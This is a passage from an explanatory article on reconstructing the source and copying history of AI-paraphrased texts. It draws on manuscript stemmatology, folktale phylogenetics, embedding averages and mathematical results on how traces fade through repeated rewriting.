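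Neither of these clues has much to do with copying itself, and the first would disappear if a language model had also written the source text. Training also requires sets of texts with a known copying history (20 to 30 trees were enough here), and an investigator with a batch of anonymous posts probably won't have any that come from the same process.

If the source text doesn't survive, the method still picks one of the variants as the source. Marmerola and colleagues ran it on Parzival, where the withheld texts included the common ancestor of four copies. The program correctly grouped the four together but wrongly made one of them the parent of the other three.

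### Old works with no answer key

Most of these test sets leave out problems that editors of real works face. In *On the Usability of Available Digital Tools for Reconstructive Textual Editing*, Roelli tried several programs on the *Liber Aurelii*, a late antique Latin medical text that he had already edited by hand. Neighbour joining kept the three main versions of the text apart but failed to pair two very similar manuscripts. A script he wrote with a colleague gives more weight to changes that probably happened only once. It found all the obvious pairs but still misplaced a few branches.

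Both methods made their largest mistake on a version less than half as long as the other two. A short text has fewer places to differ from other texts, so the program placed it too close to the centre of the tree and too far from its real relatives. Reworded posts of very different lengths could easily cause the same error. Contamination did even more damage. In one manuscript, a medieval physician had written readings from another branch over the original text. When Roelli added this corrected layer as a separate copy, it distorted the whole tree and separated two manuscripts at the far end that belong together.

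The programs were more useful for the *Centiloquium*, a collection of astrological sayings in a twelfth-century Latin translation. They correctly separated the translation from a later revision and got most of the smaller groups within the revision right. But the groups became clear only after Roelli removed the most obviously contaminated manuscripts by hand, and the programs couldn't place the root. He also found that changing the weight of different kinds of variation hardly affects the small groups at the edges of a tree but can easily rearrange the main branches.

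Moors and McCollum's *From a Computer-Assisted Stemma to a Phylogenetic Tree* compared two kinds of program on the *Martijn Trilogy*, a Middle Dutch poem that survives in 18 copies, many of them fragments. A program that automates the common-error method couldn't resolve the contradictions among the copies, and the contradictions increased when they raised the number of places compared from 116 to 435. A Bayesian program, which also used the dates of the copies and estimates of how often people copied and lost manuscripts, produced trees. These largely agreed with a stemma that two editors drew by hand in 1918 from the ten copies then known.

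This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because the 1918 stemma could be wrong. The smaller set of places also came from the editors' list of important variants, so the choice of places produced some of the agreement. The Bayesian program estimated that the average scribe changed between 25% and 70% of these places in a single copy. Moors and McCollum call this suspiciously high. They suspect that their assumptions about copying and loss were too strict, or that the estimate was high because the program allowed only two-way splits.

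### Machine paraphrase

Zammit also tested texts paraphrased by T5, an early Google language model. From 100 news articles, he built trees of 20 texts each, with T5 rewording between 10% and 50% of the sentences at each step. He then compared tf-idf with word embeddings, which represent single words instead of whole texts. Word embeddings might seem better suited to paraphrases, since tf-idf treats a synonym as an unrelated word. Kanojia, Dubey and colleagues used them in *Utilizing Word Embeddings based Features for Phylogenetic Tree Generation of Sanskrit Texts* because measures based on shared wording handle meaning badly.

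Tf-idf still did better. The word embeddings got most of the links right if direction is ignored, but their trees almost never had the right root. Zammit attributes this to the fact that paraphrasing hardly changes what a text is about, so a method based on meaning found little difference between the 20 texts. If one copyist replaces "ferry" with "boat" and later copies keep "boat", that word is evidence of descent, but a distance measure that treats the two words as almost equal discards most of that evidence.

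The experiment can't show how accurate either method would be on thoroughly rewritten texts, because the paraphrases were so mild. Zammit noticed that many reworded sentences differed from the originals by only a few words, and some by a single synonym. This is probably because T5 was trained to paraphrase on sentence pairs that share most of their words. The scores also suggest that the changes were small. The word embeddings became more accurate as the share of paraphrased sentences rose, so the main difficulty was that the texts were too alike to tell apart.

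In *Practical Text Phylogeny for Real-World Settings*, Shen, Forstall and colleagues (2018) found that word embeddings could compete with other methods on the edited news articles and on Wikipedia. They called them "highly effective" for a looser kind of rewriting, fan fiction based on famous fairy tales. This suggests that the best distance measure depends on how freely people rewrite. But fan writers may know a fairy tale from many different tellings, so retellings can resemble each other without going back to one source text.

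Marmerola and colleagues also ran their method on 95 short answers to five questions, written by students for plagiarism research. For each question, some students reworked the same Wikipedia article, either lightly or with new words and sentence structures, while others wrote their own answers from textbooks instead. The texts for each question therefore form a star, with the article at the centre and the reworked answers around it, plus some unrelated texts. This is close to what an investigator of reworded posts might face. The program picked the Wikipedia article as the root for three of the five questions, and a text directly connected to it in the tree for the other two. Like other tree programs, it also placed the 38 independent answers in the trees.

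For near-duplicates, an investigator can put some trust in the close groups in a computed tree, but should put very little in the text the program identifies as the source. Even that limited trust should not extend to full paraphrases. In the news-article experiments, each copy kept roughly half or more of the wording of the text it was made from, even at the heaviest settings. Dash and colleagues, by contrast, told their model to reuse as few words as possible.

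## What can be compared once a model has reworded everything?

Tree-building programs need texts that still share enough wording to line up in columns. Here is an invented post about a swimming pool, followed by two paraphrases of it, P and Q:

- Source: Marsh Lane pool will shut in June because its boiler failed twice last winter. A new boiler would cost £84,000, less than the town spent on Christmas lights. The pool opened in 1962, the year England won the World Cup. Joan Pike, who taught swimming there for thirty years, calls the plan "a slow puncture".
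- P: Two boiler breakdowns over the winter mean that swimmers lose Marsh Lane this June. Replacement would come to £84,000, and the festive illuminations cost more. People have gone there for a dip since 1962, when England became world champions. To Joan Pike, a former instructor, closure is "a slow puncture".
- Q: Joan Pike gave lessons at Marsh Lane for three decades. After a winter of boiler trouble, the baths are due to close at the start of summer. Decorating the streets for Christmas used up more money than fresh heating equipment would. England lifted the World Cup in the year the doors first opened.

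England won the World Cup in 1966, so the source contains a mistake. Assume that the pool really did open in 1962.

### Why the words no longer line up

The opening sentences of the source and P have 14 words each and share five of them: "Marsh", "Lane", "June", "boiler" and "winter". An alignment program has to keep each text's words in order. It can line up "Marsh", "Lane" and "June", or it can line up "boiler" and "winter", but not both, because P mentions the boiler before the pool. If the program chooses the three-word match, the other 22 words face gaps:

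```
source  -    -       ...  -     Marsh  Lane  pool  will  shut  in  -     June  because  ...  winter
P       Two  boiler  ...  lose  Marsh  Lane  -     -     -     -   this  June  -        ...  -
```

Q is harder still. Its sentence about the closure shares only "boiler" and "winter" with the source's sentence, and they appear in the opposite order, so the program can match only one of them.

In a table built from the pool texts, most columns would hold a word from one text and gaps for the others. Such words, like "north" in the ferry sentences, can't help us choose between trees.

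Giving partial credit for synonyms can still leave few matches. In *Automated Motif Indexing on the Arabian Nights*, Alyami and Finlayson (2026) aligned two English translations of the tales with a program that counted a synonym as 0.8 of a match. In their example sentence, one translator wrote of going "to the bazar" to buy "stuffs", and the other of going "to market" to buy "material". Of the 12 columns in the alignment, two matched exactly and one matched as a synonym. The rest were gaps or mismatches, including "bazar" against "market". In a check of 50 pages, the program was still about 99% accurate at finding where a page of one translation ended in the other. Building a family tree of texts would take far more matching words than finding the right page does.

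### Comparing details instead

P and Q still have a lot in common with the source. For example, all three compare the price of a boiler with the cost of the Christmas lights, which a report of a pool closing could leave out. Optional details like this one are the most obvious traits to use in place of words. The trait is whether a text keeps the detail, however it is worded.

The order of the points can serve as a trait too, and it mostly survived in the vaccine paraphrases. Order is less useful when the subject imposes it, as in a story told from beginning to end.

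Names and figures have few synonyms, so a model can drop or round a figure such as £84,000 but can't easily reword it. Quotations can also be compared if the model leaves them unchanged. However, names, figures and quotations also appear in independent reports of the same event, so sharing them doesn't prove that two texts have a common source.

Causal claims survive changes of vocabulary because they concern how facts are connected. The source and P both attribute the closure to the boiler. Q has only "after a winter of boiler trouble", which most readers would take as an explanation, though it doesn't strictly give one.

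Mistakes are the closest equivalent of the shared errors that editors look for. P repeats the false date for England's victory. Q drops the year, and its claim about the pool is still false, but only someone who knows the pool's age would notice. A model could also correct the mistake without being asked, as a good scribe would.

| Trait | Source | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler failed twice | yes | yes | no |
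| Boiler blamed for the closure | yes | yes | unclear |
| £84,000 | yes | yes | no |
| Cost compared with Christmas lights | yes | yes | yes |
| Opening linked to England's World Cup win | yes | yes | yes |
| World Cup win dated to 1962 | yes | yes | no |
| Joan Pike named | yes | yes | yes |
| Pike taught for thirty years | yes | no | yes |
| "A slow puncture" | yes | yes | no |
| Position of Pike | last | last | first |

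With this table, some of the editors' reasoning applies again. P includes the price and the quotation, which Q lacks, and Q includes Pike's thirty years of teaching, which P lacks, so neither text could have been made from the other alone. Even without the source, a reader could infer that if P and Q share one, it is some other text.

Details also help show which text came first, because a lost detail is harder to restore than a changed word. One copyist can change "old" to "small" and the next can change it back, but once a rewriter has dropped "£84,000", a later one who sees only the shortened version is very unlikely to restore the right figure. The fuller text is therefore more likely to be the earlier one, though models also add details, and a rewriter can take a missing one from another source.

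Rewording also affects how to reconstruct the source. Majority voting works well for hand-copied texts. In *Lachmannian Archetype Reconstruction for Ancient Manuscript Corpora*, Hoenen (2015) took the most common word at each place, without using a tree, and recovered the original at 87% of the places where the copies of Parzival differed. In a French test set of 13 copies, the figure was 95%. But most rewordings may well leave out something that was in the source. If a model rewords one source ten separate times and only two versions mention Pike's thirty years, the source probably mentioned them too, since two separate rewrites are unlikely to invent the same number.

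The rows of the table aren't independent, though. If a rewriter leaves Pike out, that one decision removes her name, her years of teaching, her quotation and her position, and a program would count it as four changes. One remedy is to mark the last three as "not applicable" when her name is missing.

### Retold stories

Folklorists have long worked with texts that people retell rather than copy. They compare tales by their motifs, such as a helpful animal or a lost shoe. The folklorist Stith Thompson defined a motif as the smallest element of a tale that can persist in tradition, and thought it had to be unusual or striking to do so. Folklorists also sort tales into types, each numbered in the ATU index, which is named after its compilers Aarne, Thompson and Uther.

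Tales that resemble Little Red Riding Hood (ATU 333) are hard to classify in the ATU index. In that type, a wolf attacks one girl in her grandmother's house, while in The Wolf and the Kids (ATU 123), a wolf attacks several young animals in their own home. In many African tales, an ogre attacks a girl in her own home, so they partly fit both types. East Asian tales about a tiger who poses as a grandmother are just as hard to classify.

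In *The Phylogeny of Little Red Riding Hood*, Tehrani (2013) used more of the plot. He collected 58 tales from 33 populations and coded them for 72 traits, such as the kind of villain, the tricks the villain uses, and whether the victim escapes. He analysed the coded traits with maximum parsimony, a Bayesian program and NeighbourNet, which draws networks like the rectangle for the ferry sentences.

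All three methods found the same main groups:

| Group | Parsimony, share of bootstrap trees | Bayesian probability |
|---|---|---|
| Little Red Riding Hood and close relatives | 62% | 87% |
| The Wolf and the Kids, with most African tales | 49% | 55% |
| East Asian tales | 35% | 64% |

The analysis grouped one African tale, from the Ibo of Nigeria, with the European versions of Little Red Riding Hood. Its collector had already suspected that it was a retelling of the western story. The Grimms' version also appeared where expected, given that it is known to draw on Charles Perrault's version of 1697. These results are reassuring, but the groups are weakly supported. The parsimony program found 5,740 equally good trees, and the familiar form of Little Red Riding Hood formed a group in only 20% of the bootstrap trees.

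Tehrani also measured how well the traits fitted a tree, using the retention index. Its formula is

RI = (g − s) / (g − m),

where s is the number of changes the tree needs, m is the number it would need if every trait fitted perfectly, and g is the number needed by a star, which has no groupings at all. For the best ferry tree, s is 6, m is 5 and g is 9, so the index is 0.75. The folktales scored 0.72, compared with an average of 0.59 for 21 other cultural datasets and 0.61 for 21 biological ones. So plot details can fit a tree about as well as the traits of living things do. The index can't tell us whether the tales had a common origin, because it only measures how neatly the similarities nest.

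Tehrani concluded that the East Asian tales were a blend of Little Red Riding Hood and The Wolf and the Kids. When he removed the East Asian tales, the bootstrap support for separating the other two types rose from 62% to 83%. That is consistent with blending, but removing any badly placed group might have a similar effect, and he doesn't report removing a different group for comparison.

A blog post, *The phylogenetics of Little Red Riding Hood* (2013), objected that Tehrani's trees had no root and so couldn't show who borrowed from whom. The post tried four ways of adding one, and in three of them the East Asian tales split off before the two western types separated, as in a theory Tehrani had rejected. Tehrani replied in the comments that his paper did contain an analysis with rooted trees. There he put the root where that theory required it, then tested whether the western types' common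 ancestor had contained five episodes that the East Asian tales share with one western type or the other, including the "What big eyes you have!" dialogue. Parsimony put none of the five in the ancestor, and the Bayesian program gave none a probability above 0.34 of having been there.

This is decent evidence that the western tales did not inherit those episodes from an older Asian story. The blogger's rooting methods are also weak evidence, since they depend on assumptions about how steadily tales change. But the case for blending depends largely on which episodes happen to appear in early written versions, and oral tales have few of those.

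Other critics questioned the data. In Science News' *Little Red Riding Hood gets an evolutionary makeover*, the folklorist Timothy Tangherlini objected that the sample was small, that many of the texts came from edited or translated collections, and that the chosen story elements may not apply across cultures. Regina Bendix, another folklorist, called the analysis unreliable and said it didn't explain why people kept telling the story. Folklorists care about that question, but the lack of an explanation isn't an argument against the tree.

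Open Graves, Open Minds' *Origins of the Fairy Tale* raises the most important objection for anyone tracing AI texts, in a critique of a later study of the same kind. Storytellers often invent similar plots independently, so similarity alone doesn't show that the tales are related. Tehrani chose tales that folklorists had already placed in or near two known types, but an investigator with anonymous posts has no such classification to start from.

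Tehrani later returned to the story with two computer scientists, Nguyen and Roos. Their paper, *Oral Fairy Tale or Literary Fake?*, asked whether Perrault adapted an oral tale or the oral versions come from his book. They coded 23 texts for the presence or absence of 58 traits, leaving out any trait found in only one text. Their new program, PhyloDAG, allows a surviving text to be the ancestor of others and a text to have more than one source. In all three networks with the best statistical support, Perrault drew on an oral tradition, although two of the three did worse in some direct comparisons with networks in which he invented the tale.

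An older network program, run on the same table, linked an eleventh-century Latin poem to a modern children's book. Tehrani and colleagues reread both texts, found nothing that connected them, and attributed the link to an error in the estimate. With 58 yes-or-no traits, a few chance agreements can produce a false link, so it makes sense to check any surprising link against the texts.

### Translations as evidence

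A translation may not share a single word with its original, yet editors of the New Testament use early translations as evidence for the Greek text. Where Greek manuscripts disagree, the translation may show which reading the translator had in front of him. VorlageLLM, a program by Robert Turnbull, uses language models to make that judgement. (A *Vorlage* is the text that a scribe or translator worked from.)

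The program goes through the places where the Greek copies differ, such as the start of 1 Corinthians, where some have "Christ Jesus" and others "Jesus Christ". A model picks out the corresponding words in the translation. The program then uses embeddings to find similar passages elsewhere in the same translation, and gives them to the model as examples of how this translator works. If the translator often changes the order of names, "Jesus Christ" in the translation is poor evidence for "Jesus Christ" in the Greek. The model selects every Greek reading that could lie behind the translation and writes a paragraph justifying its choice. Several models can do this separately and vote, and a reading stays in if the vote on it is tied. This produces a table that includes the translation as one more text and that a tree-building program can use.

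Two features of this procedure would suit paraphrases. The model may choose more than one reading of an ambiguous phrase, such as Q's "after a winter of boiler trouble", where a coder would have to decide yes or no. The program also records the words behind each decision, so a person can check them. Further training can make models better at matching those words. *Evaluating Large Language Models with a Word Level Translation Alignment Task* found that it made open-weight models (which anyone can download) significantly better at pairing Ancient Greek words with English ones.

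Paraphrases are harder to trace than translations in other ways. The editor of a Greek text already has a list of readings to choose between, whereas an investigator of anonymous posts has to draw up a list of traits to compare. A translator also tends to have settled habits, while someone running a campaign can change the model or the prompt for every post. VorlageLLM shows how to do the matching, but its documentation gives no accuracy figures.

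### Can a model do the coding?

An investigator can code ten traits in three posts by hand in a few minutes, but would probably want a model to do it for hundreds of posts. In *Large language models for folktale type automation based on motifs*, Arčon, Robnik-Šikonja and Tratnik (2025) had GPT-4.5 mark each motif on a list as present or absent in versions of Cinderella. They compared its answers with human coding of 13 tales, judged the results satisfactory, and then applied the method to 77 tales in English and 33 in Slovene.

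Their main difficulty was choosing which motifs to compare. They began with 15 motifs that define the type in the index, but only three of these appeared in more than two thirds of the tales. Very few Cinderellas have glass shoes, for example. So they drew up 14 broader motifs, turning "glass shoes" into "extraordinary clothing and ornaments", and five of those met that threshold. Broader motifs make sense for describing a type of tale, but they would be risky for tracing a source, because plenty of unrelated stories have extraordinary clothing. In the pool texts, "cost compared with Christmas lights" could become "complaint about council spending", which would fit many unrelated letters to a local newspaper.

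Alyami and Finlayson give a better idea of the error rate. They and their assistants checked 58,450 pairings of a sentence from the *Arabian Nights* with a motif, and found the motif in 2,670 of them. Their best system, a version of the model Llama 3 that they trained on such examples, reached an F₁ score of 0.85. This score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of reported motifs that are present and R is the share of present motifs that the system reports. If P and R were both 85%, about one in seven reported motifs would be wrong, and the system would miss about one in seven of those present.

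People don't always agree on the right answer either. Alyami and Finlayson measured agreement between their human coders with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters when most answers are "no". Two people who each said yes to a random 5% of cases would agree about 90% of the time. Kappa was 0.85 for motifs that a sentence expressed plainly, but 0.53 for those it expressed indirectly. "Seven daughters" is easy to spot. "Resourcefulness" is harder when the text only describes servants secretly building a raft.

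A model told to avoid the source's words will produce more of these indirect expressions, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to full paraphrases. Newer models would likely do better than Llama 3 at this task, but they can't settle cases where careful readers disagree about what a sentence implies. Names, figures and quotations are largely free of this problem, which is a good reason to give them priority.

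Coding mistakes matter more if they all go the same way. A model given the suspected source, or a list of questions drawn from it, may report the source's details in posts that don't contain them, creating the agreement that the investigator is looking for. Voting between models doesn't help if they share this bias. It would be safer to code each post separately without revealing which text is under suspicion, mix in background texts, and require the model to quote the words that support each "yes".

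### Averaging the rewrites

Comparing embeddings doesn't require a list of traits. If several rewrites of a text scatter around it in different directions, their average should lie closer to the original than most of the rewrites do. *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models* (Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo, 2025) tested this idea on a simple star, where every rewrite is made directly from the original. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 100 news items, and six other models paraphrased each one with various prompts. The researchers compared the embedding of each original with the mean and the median of its rewrites' embeddings.

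| Compared with the original | Paraphrase | Paraphrase with a positive or negative slant |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the rewrites | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| Mean of the rewrites | 0.960 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3 | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.899 | 0.963 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.895 | 0.981 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.847 | 0.938 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.845 | 0.870 |

The numbers are average cosine similarities. For plain paraphrases, the median came closer to the original than any single model did, although its lead over Llama 3 wasn't statistically significant. It's easy to see why averaging helps. Suppose the embedding of rewrite i is s + b + eᵢ, where s is the source's embedding, b is a shift that all the rewrites share, and eᵢ is the deviation of that one rewrite. The mean of n rewrites is then

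s + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

If the individual deviations are independent, they partly cancel, and their combined size shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rewrites. The shared shift b doesn't shrink, so if every model drops the same awkward detail, more rewrites won't bring it back.

The result for slanted rewrites is less impressive than it looks because three of the models were told to write from a negative point of view and the other three from a positive one, so the slants could cancel in the average. In a real campaign, all the texts would probably lean the same way.

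Aguilar-Canto and colleagues also suggest that the model that changes the text least may be a better guide to the original than the median, and compare this with Bédier's advice to rely on one good manuscript. Their results give little support for this. For plain paraphrases, no model beat the median on average, and their example is a single text. For slanted rewrites, Phi-4 mini beat the median by 0.0006, which wasn't statistically significant, and it ranked only fourth of the six on plain paraphrases. Someone without the original would have no obvious way to know which model to trust.

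A similarity of 0.961 doesn't show that the median could pick out the right source. All 100 originals were news items written by the same model from the same stock of phrases, so they may closely resemble one another. If the median for one item also scored 0.95 against many of the other 99 originals, 0.961 would be weak evidence of which one it came from. Aguilar-Canto and colleagues had the texts needed to check this but report no such comparison.

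Their news items would also be good for testing content traits. Each began as a headline with seven slots: who acted, what they did, to what, by what method, for what reason, where and when. A program filled each slot at random from ten options, so there are ten million possible headlines, and two random ones would match in fewer than one slot on average. Counting how many of the seven details survive in each rewrite would directly test whether they still identify the right original.

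## What happens to the traces when a text is rewritten many times?

A detail such as the price of the swimming pool's boiler may well survive one rewording, but some AI texts go through many more. The fake Malaysian news site, for example, had Claude rewrite articles several times before publication. Mathematicians have worked out how quickly traces of a source fade when copyists make random errors. Language models' changes are less random, so these results are only a starting point.

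### A trait that flips

Suppose a trait has only two possible states, such as "ferry" and "boat", and every copyist switches it to the other one with probability e. At the end of a chain of n copies, the probability that the last text has the source's word is

½ [1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ].

With e = 0.1, this probability is 90% after one copy, 66% after five and 55% after ten. In a single chain, it always falls towards 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, unless the copyists never make a mistake.

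Making several copies of each text can prevent this. Suppose every text has b copies, each of those has b copies in turn, and we can see only the latest generation. If

b(1 − 2e)² > 1,

then our chance of guessing the source's word stays above 50% by some fixed margin, however many generations go by. Otherwise it falls to 50%. Mathematicians call this condition the Kesten–Stigum bound. The first half follows from work that Kesten and Stigum published in 1966, but a proof of the second half came only in 1995. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, extended the result to trees that branch unevenly, where a kind of average takes the place of b.

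To see where the condition comes from, score each "ferry" as +1 and each "boat" as −1, and add up the scores in the latest generation. If the source had "ferry", each text's expected score after n generations is (1 − 2e)ⁿ. There are bⁿ texts, so the expected total is [b(1 − 2e)]ⁿ. Random errors scatter the total by at least roughly √(bⁿ). Dividing the expected total by this scatter gives [√b (1 − 2e)]ⁿ, which grows with n only if b(1 − 2e)² is greater than 1. (The true ratio levels off instead of growing forever, because texts with a common ancestor also share its errors.)

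| Copies of each text (b) | The trace lasts if e is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (it always fades) |
| 2 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.276 |
| 10 | 0.342 |
| 25 | 0.400 |

With e = 0.3, five copies of each text are too few. With ten copies, a reader who makes the best use of the latest generation will be right at least 71% of the time, according to a lower bound from Evans and colleagues.

A star is much easier to work with, because every text is only one step from the source. With e = 0.3 and 25 direct rewrites, a majority vote recovers the source's word about 98% of the time. An extra step costs a lot, and it costs more if the texts share intermediate copies:

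| How the 25 texts came about | Majority vote is right |
|---|---|
| Each directly from the source | 98% |
| Each through its own intermediate copy | 79% |
| Five from each of five intermediate copies | 74% |

This fits a general result, proved by Evans and colleagues, that separate lines of copying carry at least as much information about the source as lines of the same length that share some copying steps.

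Most words have more than one alternative, which helps the trace survive because copyists who change a word rarely choose the same replacement. Agreement between texts is therefore stronger evidence of a common source. If there are q possible words and a copyist who makes a change is equally likely to pick any of the others, 1 − 2e becomes 1 − qe/(q − 1). With ten possible words and e = 0.3, the trace lasts if each text has three copies, whereas a trait with only two states would need seven.

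For traits with five or more states, Sly (2008) showed in *Reconstruction of symmetric Potts Models* that the bound isn't exact and some trace can survive below it. Mossel and Peres proved in *Information flow on trees* that a simple count of the states in the latest generation, such as a majority vote, becomes useless below the bound, even when the full pattern of which text has which state still holds information. Someone who knows the stemma can therefore sometimes recover a trace that a majority vote would miss.

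### Rewriting in circles

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase human-written English sentences 15 times, each time starting from the previous version. In every round they sampled ten paraphrases and kept the one the model gave the highest probability.

The versions settled into alternating between two forms, even though a sentence can be phrased in many ways. One source sentence described the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, as "a balance" that keeps 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". In round 7 it was "a safeguard" against their "dominating the minority", in round 8 "a protection" against their "overpowering the minority", and in round 9 "safeguard" and "dominating" again.

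To measure the alternation, Wang and colleagues compared each version with the one from two rounds earlier. Their periodicity score is

τ = 1 − [1/(M − 2)] Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), with i running from 3 to M,

where Tᵢ is the version after i rounds, M is the number of rounds, and d is the edit distance between two versions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means that every version exactly repeats the one from two rounds before. For six of the models, the scores on English sentences ranged from 0.60 (Llama 3 70B) to 0.86 (Qwen2.5 7B).

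A text that stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score isn't enough to show alternation. Comparing every round with every other gives better evidence. The odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the even-numbered ones.

The pattern persisted when Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when they rotated among four models. Prompting for more varied grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, versions two rounds apart had an average edit distance of only 0.33, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, increased the differences, but the alternation continued until the output became nonsense. Other tasks in which each step can undo the last, such as translating a text back and forth, gave scores of 0.65 to 0.87.

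However, keeping the most probable of ten candidates pushes a chain towards repetition. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle when the models always took the most probable next word. When GPT-4o-mini chose its words with some randomness, between 66% and 76% of chains still produced at least one new sentence in rounds 451 to 500.

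The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if it differed at all from earlier ones, whereas Wang and colleagues measured degrees of similarity. The random chains also kept returning to earlier sentences. In the chains that Geng and colleagues could model, about ten sentences accounted for an estimated 62 to 74% of the rounds. Exact repeats of whole paragraphs were uncommon within 50 rounds, but single sentences often reappeared. Much-rewritten texts are therefore likely to cluster around a few phrasings, without necessarily repeating them exactly.

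### Losing the direction

Wang and colleagues also tested how predictable each step was, using perplexity. If a model gives the N words (or pieces of words) of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

exp[−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ].

Perplexity equals 1 if a language model is certain of every word in a text, and it rises as the text becomes harder to predict. Researchers measured the perplexity of each version given the one before it, then of each version given the one after it. Rewrites soon became very predictable from the versions before them. Predicting an earlier version from its rewrite was hard at first, but after several rounds it was about as easy as predicting the rewrite.

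This makes rooting harder, because rooting depends on changes that are easier to make than to undo, such as a careless scribe's slip from "ac talibus" to "actibus". If two phrasings turn into each other equally easily, there is no such reason to put either first. In an example from Geng and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B alternated between the source sentence, "We begin with a prologue", and "We start with a prologue". Someone who found both sentences couldn't tell which was the source.

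The two-state model also can't identify the root. Because a switch is equally likely in both directions, the observed texts have the same probability wherever the root is. Biologists call this the Cavender–Farris model, as Pachter explains in *An Introduction to Reconstructing Ancestral Genomes*, and use it as the simplest description of how traits change along a tree. More realistic models of DNA are usually reversible too, which is one reason biologists use outgroups.

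The first rewrite may be an exception. Because the human original was hard to predict from its paraphrase, it might stand out if it survives among the variants, much as Marmerola and colleagues' classifiers could identify human-written news articles. But human writing tends to be harder for language models to predict than their own, so the backward perplexity would probably start high even if the first paraphrase had lost nothing.

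Lost details, such as the £84,000, can still show direction, however often the phrasing has gone back and forth.

### What a chain drops and adds

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrite a news article repeatedly, with each version based on the one before, as in the game of telephone. They wrote a 195-word article about a council's plan to renovate three libraries, marked 26 details in it, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps. On average, 8.8 details survived. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the chains stayed at about nine details. The final texts were roughly 50 words long.

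The name of the city survived in every chain, and the name of the council in half of them. The $4.7 million budget also lasted well. Dates survived 35% of the time and the council's 6–3 vote 30%. Percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly vanished within a few rewrites. This ranking comes from a single article with only one place name and one sum of money, so the exact order may not hold elsewhere. It is still discouraging for anyone tracing a source, because any independent report of the decision would also mention the place, the council and the budget. Quotations, which looked promising for tracing after one rewording, seem to be a poor choice after many.

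Some of the loss probably occurred because Ghafouri and Ferrara told the model to pass on "the important parts", which implies that it can leave things out. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critique of experiments with groups of AI agents, warns that telling models to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may have the opposite effect and make texts look more durable than they are. An operator who wants every talking point in every post would presumably ask the model to keep the facts, so well over nine details could survive.

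Chains also add things. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate texts out of English and back 100 times. One text reported that a lorry driver had received a fine after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. With Llama 3.1 8B translating through Thai, it changed like this:

| Round | Vehicle at the centre | Money | Explosion |
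|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lorry | Car worth £50,000 | no |
| 10 | Bus | Fine of $50,000 | no |
| 50 | Bus | Compensation of $50,000 | yes |
| 100 | Small car | Compensation of $50,000 | yes |

The number 50,000 lasted through all 100 rounds, although its currency and purpose changed. A program that checked only for the number would count it as a surviving detail. The explosion appeared somewhere between rounds 10 and 50 and was still there at the end. An editor would treat it as a shared error that correctly links the later versions. So a chain of rewrites that destroys evidence of its source can also create good evidence of a later common ancestor. An investigator who has only late versions might reconstruct that ancestor, including the explosion, and mistake it for the original message.

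The damage depended heavily on the setting. When news articles were translated back and forth, the same model lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. In a separate test of rephrasing in English, mixing three models caused more loss than using any one of them alone. With almost no randomness in the model's output, translation through French lost a little in the first two rounds and then held steady. These were small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes such as turning a lorry into a bus.

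### What a majority vote recovers

The 98% for a star assumed that a copyist was equally likely to change either word into the other. Suppose instead that a model changes "shut" to "close" with probability 0.6 and "close" to "shut" with probability 0.05. If the source has "shut", a majority vote is right only 15% of the time with 25 direct rewrites, and less than 2% of the time with 100. More rewrites make the vote more likely to be wrong because it recovers the word the model tends to produce.

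The source's word still affects how many rewrites use "close". About 15 of the 25 rewrites should have "close" if the source had "shut", and about 24 if the source had "close". Someone who knew how often the model swaps these words could tell the two cases apart, and could learn those rates by having the same model reword test sentences.

In a chain, this trace disappears quickly. After three rounds, "close" appears in 88% of the chains that began with "shut" and in 93% of those that began with "close". After five rounds, both figures are 92%. The Kesten–Stigum bound is less useful here as well. According to *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels*, the bound is exact when the two probabilities are nearly equal, but when they are uneven, some trace can survive beyond it.

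Studies of how people learn from one another predict the same kind of drift. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarises the theory that if each learner sees only the previous one's output, the chain moves away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expect. In one chain from Geng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B started from "We begin with a prologue" and then alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Reconstructing the source by a vote over these versions would restore "with a prologue" but not "we", which disappeared in the first round and never returned.

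How strongly a chain drifts depends on the task. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models and measured properties such as length and positivity at both ends. They fitted the line

final value = I + s × initial value,

where I and s are numbers estimated from the chains. If s is 0, the end of the chain holds no trace of the starting value. If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process pulls every text towards I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. Rephrasing had the weakest pull of their three tasks, and asking for a continuation of the text had the strongest. The attractors also differed between models. Texts tended to get shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini, so the length of a much-rewritten text may be better evidence of the model than of the source.

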